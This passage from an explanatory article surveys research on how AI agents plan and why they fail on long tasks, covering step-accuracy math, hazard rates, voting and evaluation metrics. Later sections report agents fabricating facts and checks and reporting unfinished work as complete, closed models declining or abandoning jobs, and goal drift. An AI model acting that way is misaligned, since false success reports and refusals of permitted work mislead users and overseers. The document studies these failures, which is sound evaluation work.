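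That inference is doubtful, especially for the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. A solver that gets each move right with 99% probability would complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. Its success rate would collapse even though its accuracy on each move stayed the same. The classical planner Scorpion Maidu also failed about a third of the competition tasks, which doesn't show that it can't plan. The puzzle size at which a model fails is informative, but a sharp drop in its success rate isn't good evidence about how it reasons.

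Tests in which the model acts and sees the result more closely resemble an agent's work. *MindTopo* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on five visual puzzle games, played one action at a time, with a new picture after each action. In one game, the model tries to trap a cat on a grid of hexagons by blocking one cell per turn. The cat moves after every block, so the model has to keep revising its plan.

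Planning with feedback has improved fast, but the best model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, still won only 50% of games overall. Two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, won 8% and 20%, and random play wins about 0.5%. Astra won 52% of the cat games. It did worst, at 21%, on a game in which the player moves plugs around a board until no two ropes cross.

All 13 models scored lower on the games than on questions about similar pictures, such as whether a rope has a knot in it. Astra scored 60% on the questions. Ge and colleagues interpret the difference between game and question scores as a gap between understanding a spatial relation and acting on it. But the questions may be easier than the games, and random guessing scores 8% on the questions. A model could also lose a game by misreading a picture rather than by planning badly.

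### Counting progress through a fixed sequence

Most of these tests give no credit for an incomplete plan, so an agent that goes wrong on the last move gets the same score as one that goes wrong on the first. In the studies they surveyed, Chen and colleagues found a common complaint that a single pass-or-fail result becomes less informative as tasks get longer. Evaluators can get more information from each run by dividing the task into a fixed sequence of stages and counting how many the agent completes.

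The UK AI Security Institute counts completed steps in The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company's computer network. Each step is a stage of the attack, not a single command and its response. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview completed about 22 steps on average with a budget of 100 million tokens. If an agent uses the whole budget, that is more than four million tokens per completed step, so one step can take a lot of work.

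GPT-5.5 completed all 32 steps in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three of ten. With so few attempts, a difference of one run doesn't show which model is better. If the average step counts come from the same attempts, GPT-5.5 averaged about 19 or 20 steps in its failed runs and Claude Mythos Preview about 18, both more than half of the 32.

Models with the same average can fail in different ways. On a 32-step task, a model that always stops at step 22 has the same average as one that finishes half its runs and stops at step 12 in the others. The first model probably finds one particular stage too hard, while the second can do every stage but not reliably. Evaluators need the step reached in each run to tell the two apart, which matters because they would call for different precautions.

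Counting steps also treats them as equal. If the last ten steps are much harder than the first ten, an agent that completes 22 of 32 has done much less than 69% of the work. The count also depends on how the evaluators divided the task. They could split one stage into three and raise an agent's score without any change in its behaviour. Step counts are therefore more useful for comparing models on the same simulation than for comparing one simulation with another.

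According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, no model had completed the institute's other test, Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. The Decoder notes that the tests had no active defenders, no security monitoring, and no penalty for actions that would trigger alarms on a real network. The results show how far an agent can get through a long series of dependent stages when, as in the Tower of Hanoi, nobody is working against it and it has time to recover from its mistakes, which a real defender might not allow.

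The method works only for tasks whose steps evaluators can list in order beforehand. Two good programmers might fix the faults in the invoicing program in different orders, or one might replace the faulty part and never encounter some of them. An agent that found a better route than the expected one could then appear to have made less progress.

### Planning without writing anything down

Every test so far judges a plan by the text or actions a model produces, but a model may also plan without writing the plan down. It produces text one token at a time and performs a fixed series of calculations for each token. A chain of thought lets it write down intermediate results and build on them. If it has to answer immediately, any planning has to happen within the calculations for each token.

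Anthropic researchers found direct evidence of planning in 2025, when they traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", the model activated an internal representation of the word "rabbit" before it began the second line, then wrote a line that led up to that word. When the researchers suppressed the representation, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit".

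Suppressing the word's representation showed that it helped to determine the line and wasn't just active for some unrelated reason. This is better evidence of planning than a correct answer, which a model could reach by luck or memory. But the plan covered only one short line of verse, so the experiment shows that a model can choose an endpoint in advance, not how far ahead it can do so.

Another approach is to measure how long a task a model can do without written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reported such a test in September 2026 ("CoT" stands for chain of thought). The main estimate uses 31 sets of short-answer questions on subjects including mathematics, science, logic and programming. GPT-6 Astra was instructed to answer immediately, and the records confirm that it used no hidden reasoning tokens. The calculation resembles METR's and measures the length of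 each question by the time people need to answer it.

The result is very uncertain because many of the questions were too easy for Astra. It scored at least 98% on ten sets, and the suite has too few long questions to show where Astra starts to fail. A curve fitted to the real data puts the 50% horizon at two and a half hours, with no useful upper limit. To get a more plausible figure, the post adds ten imaginary sets of questions that would take people between two and 96 hours and assumes that Astra would fail them all. The estimate then falls to about 19 minutes, with an interval of eight minutes to an hour.

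The estimate depends mostly on this assumption. With one imaginary set instead of ten, it is between one and two hours, and with twenty it can be as low as 13 minutes. A reader objected that nothing in the data justifies assuming complete failure. The reply was that the fitted curve means little when a model answers almost everything correctly, and that Astra already does badly on some much shorter puzzles, such as Sudoku. That makes failure on very long questions likely, but it doesn't determine how many imaginary sets to add. The post's best guess is 15 to 40 minutes, and it mentions a UK AI Security Institute estimate of 30 minutes for mathematics alone.

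As with METR's horizons, even a precise figure would not measure how far ahead Astra can plan. The horizon also varies with the type of question, from about 15 seconds to 2.6 hours across the 16 question sets that gave a usable estimate, including some that required longer answers. The median was two to three minutes.

Astra had some of its shortest horizons on the questions closest to planning. Its horizon was only about 20 seconds on the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi in which the solver moves coloured balls between pegs, and about a minute on chess puzzles. Astra did much better when it only had to follow a chain of links, such as looking up one item to find the next, and made no mistakes on chains of up to ten links. Such a chain is a long series of dependent steps, but it gives the model no choices to make.

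Astra could also benefit from extra text that contained no reasoning. When the prompt ended with a meaningless count from 1 to 500, its score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, from 77%. This is probably because each extra token, even a meaningless one, allows the model to do more computation. The gain was much smaller on most other question sets, and the score fell on one about strategic deception. A long answer with no visible reasoning may therefore involve more planning than a one-word answer.

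These tests measure single answers. An agent on a long task produces many thousands of tokens, and to follow an unwritten plan it would have to work the plan out again at each step or keep it in some form that lasts between steps. A horizon measured on separate questions doesn't show whether a model can do either, and anyone who monitors agents by reading their reasoning needs to know.

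## Why small error rates add up over many steps

One explanation for why agents succeed less often on longer tasks is that each step adds a small risk of a fatal mistake. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on the other steps, and never recovers from a mistake. Its chance of completing an n-step task is then pⁿ. If p is 99%, the agent completes 82% of 20-step tasks but only 37% of 100-step tasks.

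Solving pⁿ = s gives the number of steps at which the success rate drops to s:

n = ln s / ln p

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

When the per-step accuracy p is close to 1, the horizon, or the number of steps a model has an even chance of completing without error, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the horizon. Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add about one correct answer on a test of 100 separate questions, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* uses this formula to argue that slow progress on short tests is compatible with exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete. Each doubling of the horizon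 requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the one before.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun started from similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Under the formula, agents will eventually be able to complete long tasks if developers can keep reducing the error rate, but not if the error rate has a floor.

A weakness of the formula is that the number of steps depends on the tools. The invoicing job from the first section might take twenty steps with one scaffold and sixty with another. At 99% step accuracy, the formula gives success rates of 82% and 55%, even though the work is the same. Each of the sixty smaller steps is presumably less risky, and if their accuracy is about 99.7%, the success rate is again 82%. A better model would tie the risk to the amount of work rather than the number of steps.

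### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a version that does this. He suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning that its chance of failing in the next minute of a task, given no failure so far, is always the same. The minutes are those a human would need, as in METR's measurements. The agent's success rate on a task of length t is then

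S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% horizon. Radioactive atoms decay according to the same formula, so h is the agent's half-life.

Under this model, doubling a task's length squares the success rate. Ord uses this to explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't simply repeat the process to complete two days' work. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

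Given the 50% horizon, the model also predicts the horizon at any other success rate. The 80% horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, or about a third. The 90% horizon should be about a seventh as long, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

When Ord wrote, the best model METR had measured was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. From that figure, the constant-hazard model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had measured 15, which Ord considered within the margin of error. His exponential curve appeared to fit METR's results about as well as METR's logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He had not run a formal statistical comparison and called the evidence only suggestive.

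Agents may fail long tasks because those tasks contain many subtasks, and failing any one of them means failing the whole task. If so, agents are bad at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better. METR's contractors succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their chance of failing had stayed constant as they worked, they would have succeeded on 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%.

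### The prediction fails

The half-life model, which assumes a constant failure rate, fits Claude Opus 4.5 poorly. From the agent's 50% horizon of 289 minutes, it predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The agent was much less reliable on short tasks than the half-life model predicts.

One agent's horizons are weak evidence, because the slopes fitted to individual agents are noisy. But the same pattern appears across models. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, withdrew his hypothesis after seeing an analysis that used the Weibull curve:

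S(t) = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

λ sets the length scale, and k determines how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is the same as Ord's original. If k is below 1, the hazard falls, and if k is above 1, it rises. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6. For METR's human contractors, k was about 0.37.

Even a k of 0.6 predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Opus 4.5, longer than METR's estimate of 27. Matching that estimate would take a k of about 0.48. Ord had expected this model to have a low, human-like k and was puzzled when its estimated k was close to that of other agents. He suggested there may be too little data on any single model.

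The choice of curve matters most at high success rates. For Opus 4.5, the 99% horizon is about four minutes under a constant hazard but seven seconds under METR's logistic curve. Ord reports that the Weibull curve's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the logistic curve's, although the two curves fit the available results almost equally well.

Ord concluded in February that an agent's hazard declines during a task, so an agent that hasn't failed in the first hour is less likely to fail in the second. This is plausible, since an agent that misunderstands its instructions may be bound to fail from the start. But METR's curves compare success on short tasks with success on different, longer tasks, rather than following an agent through a single task, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern as a declining hazard.

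### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Suppose half of all tasks are easy for an agent and half are hard, regardless of length. The agent has a constant hazard on each task, with a half-life of 16 hours on easy tasks and one hour on hard ones.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 96% | 50% | 73% |
| 2 hours | 92% | 25% | 58% |
| 3 hours | 88% | 13% | 50% |
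| 4 hours | 84% | 6% | 45% |

From the last column alone, the agent appears to have a 27% chance of failing in the first hour but only a 10% chance of failing in the fourth if it gets that far. Its hazard seems to fall, even though it is constant within each task. The overall success rate declines more slowly on longer tasks because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy ones. The 80% horizon in this example is about 40 minutes, but with a single half-life of three hours it would be 58 minutes.

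Ord raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and METR's repeated runs of GPT-5 suggest that differences between tasks are large. On about two-thirds of the tasks near GPT-5's horizon, every run ended the same way. If every run had an independent 50% chance of success, six runs would all end the same way on only about 3% of the tasks.

A feature of the task, such as an unfamiliar tool or an instruction the agent consistently misreads, often determines the result before the run begins. The pⁿ model leaves this out because it assumes the same accuracy for every step of every task.

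Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that a mixture of tasks with constant hazards can exactly reproduce an agent's logistic curve if the agent's 80% horizon is no more than a quarter as long as its 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 meets this condition, because its 80% horizon is less than a tenth as long as its 50% horizon. A suitable mixture of tasks with rising hazards can also reproduce its curve, so measuring the curve more precisely would not show whether the hazards within tasks are constant or rising.

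Repeated runs can help test whether an agent's hazard, its chance of failing per minute of a task, stays constant as tasks get longer. If it does, the agent is as likely to pass a one-hour task in both of two runs as to pass a two-hour task of the same difficulty per minute. So if the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at both lengths, the share of one-hour tasks it passes in both runs should equal its success rate on two-hour tasks. A higher share suggests that the hazard rises with task length, and a lower share suggests that it falls.

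By the same reasoning, if the hazard is constant, the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of passing four out of four runs should be a quarter of its ordinary 50% horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría in which that length was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary horizon, averaged over models. This suggests that the hazard rises as a task goes on.

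Zhao's own analysis found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. In the older of METR's two public data sets, the five strongest models all showed a rising hazard, even when he compared only runs started at different times. In the January 2026 data, nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when he included only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

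These results also depend on assumptions that Zhao couldn't check, including that runs of the same task are independent and that long tasks have the same spread of difficulty as short ones. Even if the estimates are right, they could be explained either by errors compounding as an agent works or by a task that takes a person twice as long being more than twice as hard for an agent. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would have to lengthen a task without changing anything else about it.

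### Errors that cause more errors

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* lengthened a task in this way in the running-total experiment described in the first section. In the main version, the models received one word per turn, looked up its value (a whole number from −99 to 99) and had to give the new total without writing out any reasoning.

All but the smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching the fifteenth turn without an error. A constant accuracy of about 95% per turn would produce that result, but the model started well above that. Accuracy on individual turns fell during the run, although the additions didn't get any harder.

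A model might do worse simply because its context contains more text, or because that text contains its own mistakes. To separate these two causes, the experimenters rewrote the record of the earlier turns so that anywhere from none to all of the model's past answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100.

Both causes mattered. When the record had no mistakes, the smaller models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, while models with more than 200 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) were almost perfect. When the record contained mistakes, accuracy dropped further, and greater size did not prevent this. The experimenters call this effect self-conditioning. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the most probable way, and a record full of wrong answers is most likely to continue with another wrong answer.

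Self-conditioning violates the independence assumption behind pⁿ because one mistake makes the next more likely. A run can therefore go from nearly perfect to hopeless in a way that average step accuracy does not predict. The timing of a mistake also matters, because an early one can affect every later step.

Reasoning models from the Qwen3 family did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce correct answers instead of likely continuations. It may also be that the scaffold removed their earlier reasoning from the record, and they computed each turn's answer without referring to previous ones.

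In one test, models without reasoning became more accurate when the experimenters showed them only the most recent turns, which gives some support to the second explanation. Showing only recent turns works for a running total, where only the latest total matters, but it would be risky in the invoicing job, where the agent needs to remember its earlier repairs.

Asking the Gemma 3 models to recheck their work at every turn helped at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, partly because they made arithmetic mistakes while checking.

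Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in a single answer. Without it, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six values at once. The experimenters then found the longest list that several 2025 reasoning models could each add correctly at least 80% of the time. The last column shows the constant step accuracy that would produce each result.

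| Model | Longest list at 80% success | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, although their implied step accuracies differ by less than 0.2 percentage points. These accuracies are only illustrative, because a model can add values in groups instead of one at a time. The experimenters also had models multiply chains of small matrices, which is harder to do in parallel, and again found that reasoning greatly extended what the models could do.

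*Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) found a similar decline in newer models when one answer contains a long series of simple operations. The models had to work through hundreds or thousands of records, for example by sorting a short list of codes on each line. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, the most accurate model tested, the share of correct records fell from 91% to 55% as the combined input and output grew from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000.

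When the models made mistakes, they had often lost their place in the input but could still perform the operation. In the sorting task, they kept writing correctly sorted lists long after the lists stopped matching the input. Numbering the records helped a lot, because a model could then find the next record by its number. These were open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) with reasoning switched off, so the results are only weak evidence of how quickly a reasoning agent would lose its place.

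The study also shows that average accuracy can be a poor guide to performance on whole tasks. At the longest length, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 17% of the documents entirely right. If each record independently had a 55% chance of being correct, a flawless document with hundreds of records would be practically impossible. Instead, the errors were concentrated in certain kinds of work. The model got 96% of records right in arithmetic but only 26% in rearranging tables.

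### How checking changes the arithmetic

Agents can often recover from mistakes, but the pⁿ model assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail. In the invoicing job, an agent that makes a typing error in the date code will probably see an error message on the next run and fix it. If the agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten, only one step in a thousand causes lasting damage. It then has an even chance of completing a task of 693 steps, instead of 69.

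Developers can also add checks from outside. One method is to have a model attempt each step three times, independently, and take the majority answer. The majority is right when at least two attempts are right, which has probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

For p = 0.99, this is 0.9997, so the error rate falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3,400, using three times as much computation.

A program that recognises every wrong answer is more useful than a vote, because a single correct attempt is then enough. With three attempts at each step, all three fail in only one step in a million.

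| Method, with 99% accuracy per attempt | Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 99% | 69 |
| Majority of three | 99.97% | about 2,300 |
| Majority of five | 99.999% | about 70,000 |
| Up to three attempts with a perfect checker | 99.9999% | about 693,000 |

Voting works this well only on small steps. If an agent completes a whole task correctly half the time, a majority vote over three runs is also right half the time. If it succeeds less than half the time, and its failures tend to produce the same wrong answer, voting makes a correct result less likely.

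For voting to help, the attempts also have to fail independently. Suppose a model has a 1% error rate because it always gets one kind of step wrong, and that kind makes up 1% of steps. Three attempts at such a step will agree on the wrong answer, and voting won't extend the horizon at all. The same is often true of whole tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, an agent's runs of the same task usually all succeed or all fail, so repeating a failed run usually produces another failure.

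In the running-total experiment, majority voting improved the performance of the model Gemma 3 12B only marginally, far less than written reasoning did. All the votes on a turn came from the same model given the same record, so their errors may have been correlated.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, set out to make errors rare and independent enough for voting to work on the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes at least 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write long reasoning before it answers.

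Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt gave the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. Software put that position into the next prompt. No call included a long record of earlier moves, so the model couldn't lose its place in one or pick up a habit of making mistakes from it. When Meyerson and colleagues added disks in preliminary tests, the error rate per move stayed about the same, as the constant-accuracy model assumes.

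For each move, the software collected answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, the chance that it wins with a lead of k votes is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

GPT-4.1-mini made a mistake on roughly one move in a thousand, so without voting it would have made about a thousand mistakes over the whole puzzle. With a lead of three votes, the formula gives about a one-in-a-billion chance of choosing wrong on any given move, and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of any wrong move in the full solution.

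The required lead grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so a task a thousand times as long needs only a few more votes per step. With a step accuracy of only 99%, a three-vote lead would give a 34% chance of a perfect solution, and a four-vote lead would raise that to 99%. Asking for more moves per call would greatly increase the cost, because answers that contain many moves seldom match exactly.

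Meyerson and colleagues also tried to keep errors independent. They noticed that the model was much more likely to be wrong when its answer was unusually long or badly formatted. The error rate rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten when answers exceeded about 700 tokens. The software therefore discarded any answer that was longer than 750 tokens or broke the formatting rules, and asked the model again. This had little effect on the average error rate, but it reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

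The system solved the puzzle without a wrong move. The vote settled most moves almost immediately, but one took 18 rounds for no obvious reason, which shows that the formula's single value of p is a simplification. If the model had consistently given the same wrong answer on even one of the million moves, voting would have chosen that answer and the solution would have failed.

The result is strong evidence that a persistent error rate doesn't by itself prevent a language model from completing very long tasks. It is much weaker evidence about agents' ability to do long jobs, because the experimenters did the planning by supplying the strategy and dividing the task into moves. They also knew exactly what information each call needed, and it fitted into a short prompt. Every move had one right answer under that strategy, so the software could count votes by matching identical answers.

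The invoicing job has almost none of these features. Nobody can list its steps in advance, because each repair reveals the next fault. Two correct repairs may use different code, so software must determine whether they are equivalent before counting them as votes for the same answer. If the instructions are ambiguous, several copies of a model may misread them in the same way.

Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that their system carries out a plan but doesn't devise one, and they leave open whether some important tasks can't be divided into small enough steps. In a preliminary experiment, models proposed and voted on ways to split up the multiplication of large numbers, with promising results. But multiplication is an unusually easy case, because every correct way of splitting it gives the same product.

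In less orderly work, tests can catch some mistakes, as voting did in the puzzle. An agent repairing the invoicing program can test it after every change and undo any change that makes things worse, which keeps many mistakes from accumulating. But mistakes that the tests miss can still accumulate. If the tests check that the report prints but don't compare names with totals, the program can pass them all and still send customers the wrong bills.

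## How agents fail on long tasks

A company that has an agent prepare its bills needs the agent to succeed every month, but most tests report only pass@1, the chance that a single attempt at a task succeeds. A stricter measure, pass^k, is the chance that *k* attempts at the same task all succeed. If an agent succeeds on 80% of attempts and the attempts are independent, its pass^5 is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Pass@5 usually means the chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds, which is 99.97% for this agent.

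An agent could also have a pass@1 of 80% because it always succeeds on four tasks out of five and always fails the fifth. Its pass^5 would also be 80%, and its owner could learn not to give it the fifth task. Real agents fall between these two cases. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) cite τ-bench, a test of retail tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 61% and a pass^8 of 25%. If its attempts had been independent, its pass^8 would have been only 2%.

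### Success rates on longer tasks

Khanal and colleagues gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in coding, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long they estimated a person would take, and ran each model three times per task with each of two scaffolds, for 23,392 runs in total. They left out the strongest commercial models, which they expected to be more reliable. The table gives pass@1 with the simpler scaffold.

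| Model | Up to 5 minutes | 5 to 30 minutes | 30 to 120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% | 22% | 34% |
| Mean of all ten | 76% | 60% | 51% | 52% |

In a pilot with 19 tasks, the mean fell from 67% on the shortest tasks to 33% on the next-shortest. The full study's decline from 76% to 60% is the better estimate, because the pilot had only about five tasks of each length.

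Success fell much more in some kinds of work than in others. Khanal and colleagues also scored each task from 0 to 1, with partial credit for completed subtasks. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in coding, from 0.80 to 0.63 in web research, and from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. A document job that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a coding job of the same length needs 15 to 25. People spend much of the document job reading, and a model can read a whole file in one step.

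Short tests can also mislead people choosing a model. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 30B were almost level on the shortest tasks but 20 percentage points apart on the longest.

Khanal and colleagues argue that one error must make others more likely, because success falls faster than it would if errors were independent. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of their short tasks. They treat a task of 30 to 120 minutes as four short tasks, which gives a predicted success rate of 0.758⁴, or 33%, but they observed 22%. However, their short tasks take a person at most five minutes, so a 30-minute task is at least six times as long. Six short tasks in a row would give 19%, slightly below the observed rate. The comparison therefore doesn't show that errors cause more errors, although the running-total experiment in the previous section did.

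In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened short tasks by inserting extra steps or joining several tasks together. They collected more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms. Neither model was among the strongest available in April 2026.

The robot tasks produced the steepest decline. Two arms had to move three coloured cubes, and as the tasks grew over four levels, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% to 41%, 26% and finally 7%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 96% to 4%. In the other domains, success held up at first and then dropped sharply, early on websites and later in operating systems and databases.

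These results probably overstate how badly an agent would do in practice. The model had to write the robot's whole plan before the arms moved, so it couldn't notice a dropped cube and pick it up. Wang, Bai and colleagues also chose website and operating-system tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in an earlier run. Some of those successes were presumably lucky, which would make the later decline look larger. Some of the long website tasks also combine unrelated errands, such as looking up opinions of a brush and the totals of two orders. METR wouldn't count that as one long task, because three people could each do one errand.

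In the test of single long answers by Willette and colleagues, described in the previous section, other models declined more than DeepSeek V4 Flash, which fell from 91% to 55%. Over the same range of lengths, Qwen3.5 122B fell from 88% to 44% and Falcon-H1 34B from 72% to 4%. At the longest length, Qwen3.5 122B scored only three points higher than a model from the same family with less than a third as many parameters.

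Willette and colleagues left closed models out of their results because, in pilot runs, those models often declined the job, stopped early or asked for clarification. The models they tested had no tools, whereas an agent that could run code would sort thousands of lists with a short script. The results therefore matter most for repetitive work that a script can't do, such as judging whether each of a thousand complaints deserves a refund.

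### Where a run first goes wrong

Success rates don't show when a run went wrong. Wang, Wen and colleagues had Claude read the records of 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents answering research questions, and find the earliest mistake that led to each failure. In the main collection, which supplied 88 of the runs, the median mistake came 18% of the way through. The failure typically appeared after another two-thirds of the run.

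The agents usually had the information they needed to correct themselves. In 68 of the 95 runs, something in the record contradicted the mistake before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on.

Even noticing a problem seldom helped. An agent or tool flagged a deviation in 29 runs, and the agent usually retried or made a new plan. No response fully removed the error. The new plan typically changed the next action but kept the same false belief, so the agent ran into the same problem again.

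These findings have serious limits. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failures, and successful runs may also contain early mistakes and ignored evidence. They also looked for the earliest relevant mistake, which pushes the 18% figure toward the start of the run. Many of the runs weren't very long either, since 59 came from a system whose typical run had about nine steps.

Claude's labels were also checked very little by people. In the main collection, people had earlier labelled the step that decided each failure. Claude's choice was within one step of theirs in 59% of cases, although Claude and the human labellers were answering slightly different questions. Wang, Wen and colleagues checked by hand the 11 runs in which Claude chose a later step than the human labellers, but left a broader check for later work. The study is good evidence that agents can fail even when the correction is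 available to them, but its percentages are rough.

### Wrong assumptions

Wang, Bai and colleagues' example runs show several kinds of failure, and a single run can contain more than one. In one run, an agent using an online shop's administration pages opened a report on product reviews. The page showed "126 records found", and the agent gave this as the total number of reviews. But the report was organised by product, so each record was presumably a product, which may have several reviews. The agent could have checked by opening one record.

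That run ended almost immediately, so the false assumption did no further damage. On a longer task, later work builds on such an assumption. If an agent preparing sales figures forgets to exclude deleted orders from its first table, every analysis that uses the table will be wrong, even if the agent makes no other mistake. The results may also agree with one another, which makes the error harder to spot.

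The agent looking for Alex Turner failed in a similar way. It never tested its belief that its question had reached him, although its record contained two observations that showed otherwise.

### Lost information

Another agent had to add laundry detergent to a wish list and look up a cancelled order. It added the detergent, saw that it was on the list, and found the order. Then it decided that it still had to add detergent and began searching the shop again.

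Agents can lose information in two ways. The scaffold may have cut or summarised the text, so it is no longer in the context window, or the text may still be there but not affect what the model does. Wang, Bai and colleagues label these separately. A larger context window can fix the first problem but not the second. In the detergent run, the window was presumably far from full after so few steps.

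Agents can perform much worse when they fail to use information available to them. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, describes a 2025 study of agents that use websites. The agents' success rates reached 40% to 50% on short versions of the tasks but fell below 10% when the same tasks were placed in a longer history, even though the relevant information was still in the context window. The study attributed the failures mostly to agents forgetting the objective or getting stuck in loops.

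### Repeated loops

In the run that began with the question about brushes, the agent tried to open a website's homepage. The browser went to an address on the local machine instead and displayed an error. The agent reasonably suspected that the address was wrong or the server was down, but then issued the same command again. It saw the same error, gave much the same explanation, and tried the command a third time.

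Software can easily catch a loop this simple. Khanal and colleagues' scaffold ended a run if the agent repeated the same call, with the same details, three times within six steps. An agent that changes one word of a search each time would get past this check.

They also used the mix of tools an agent calls to detect more general breakdowns, which they call meltdowns. They measured this mix by its entropy, which is zero if five calls in a row use the same tool and rises as the calls become more varied. They found that the models with the best scores on the longest tasks also had the most meltdowns. DeepSeek V3 had a meltdown in 19% of its longest runs, which they attribute to its more ambitious strategies.

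A simpler explanation is that the measure isn't detecting breakdowns. To cross the threshold of 1.711 bits, an agent has to use at least four different tools in five calls, and a capable agent might have good reasons to do that. An agent that calls the same tool over and over has an entropy of zero, so the measure would miss it.

### False reports of completion

Some agents report success without having done the work, which is harder to notice than an agent stuck in a loop. In Wang, Wen and colleagues' study, one team of agents was looking for gyms. The agent checking the results noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. Other agents gave a tool a placeholder, such as the words "your Google Maps API key" instead of an actual key, and the tool reported success.

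Claude classified 25 of the 95 original mistakes as fabrications, in which an agent asserted a fact, result or check that it didn't have. Of the failed runs, 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer, so a user who accepted every finished-looking result would have missed about three-quarters of the failures. Not all of the wrong outputs were deliberate inventions.

Sometimes the scaffold produces a false result. In 26 of the 58 failed runs in one set, the model provider's content filter blocked a request, which stopped the agent in charge of the team. In 25 of those runs, the scaffold then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the runs mostly blamed other agents, usually the one that browsed the web.

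### Drift from the assigned goal

An agent that remembers everything and avoids loops can still end up pursuing a goal other than the one its user set. Researchers call this goal drift. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested for it by putting an agent in charge of a fictional investment fund. They told the agent either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock served only one of the two goals.

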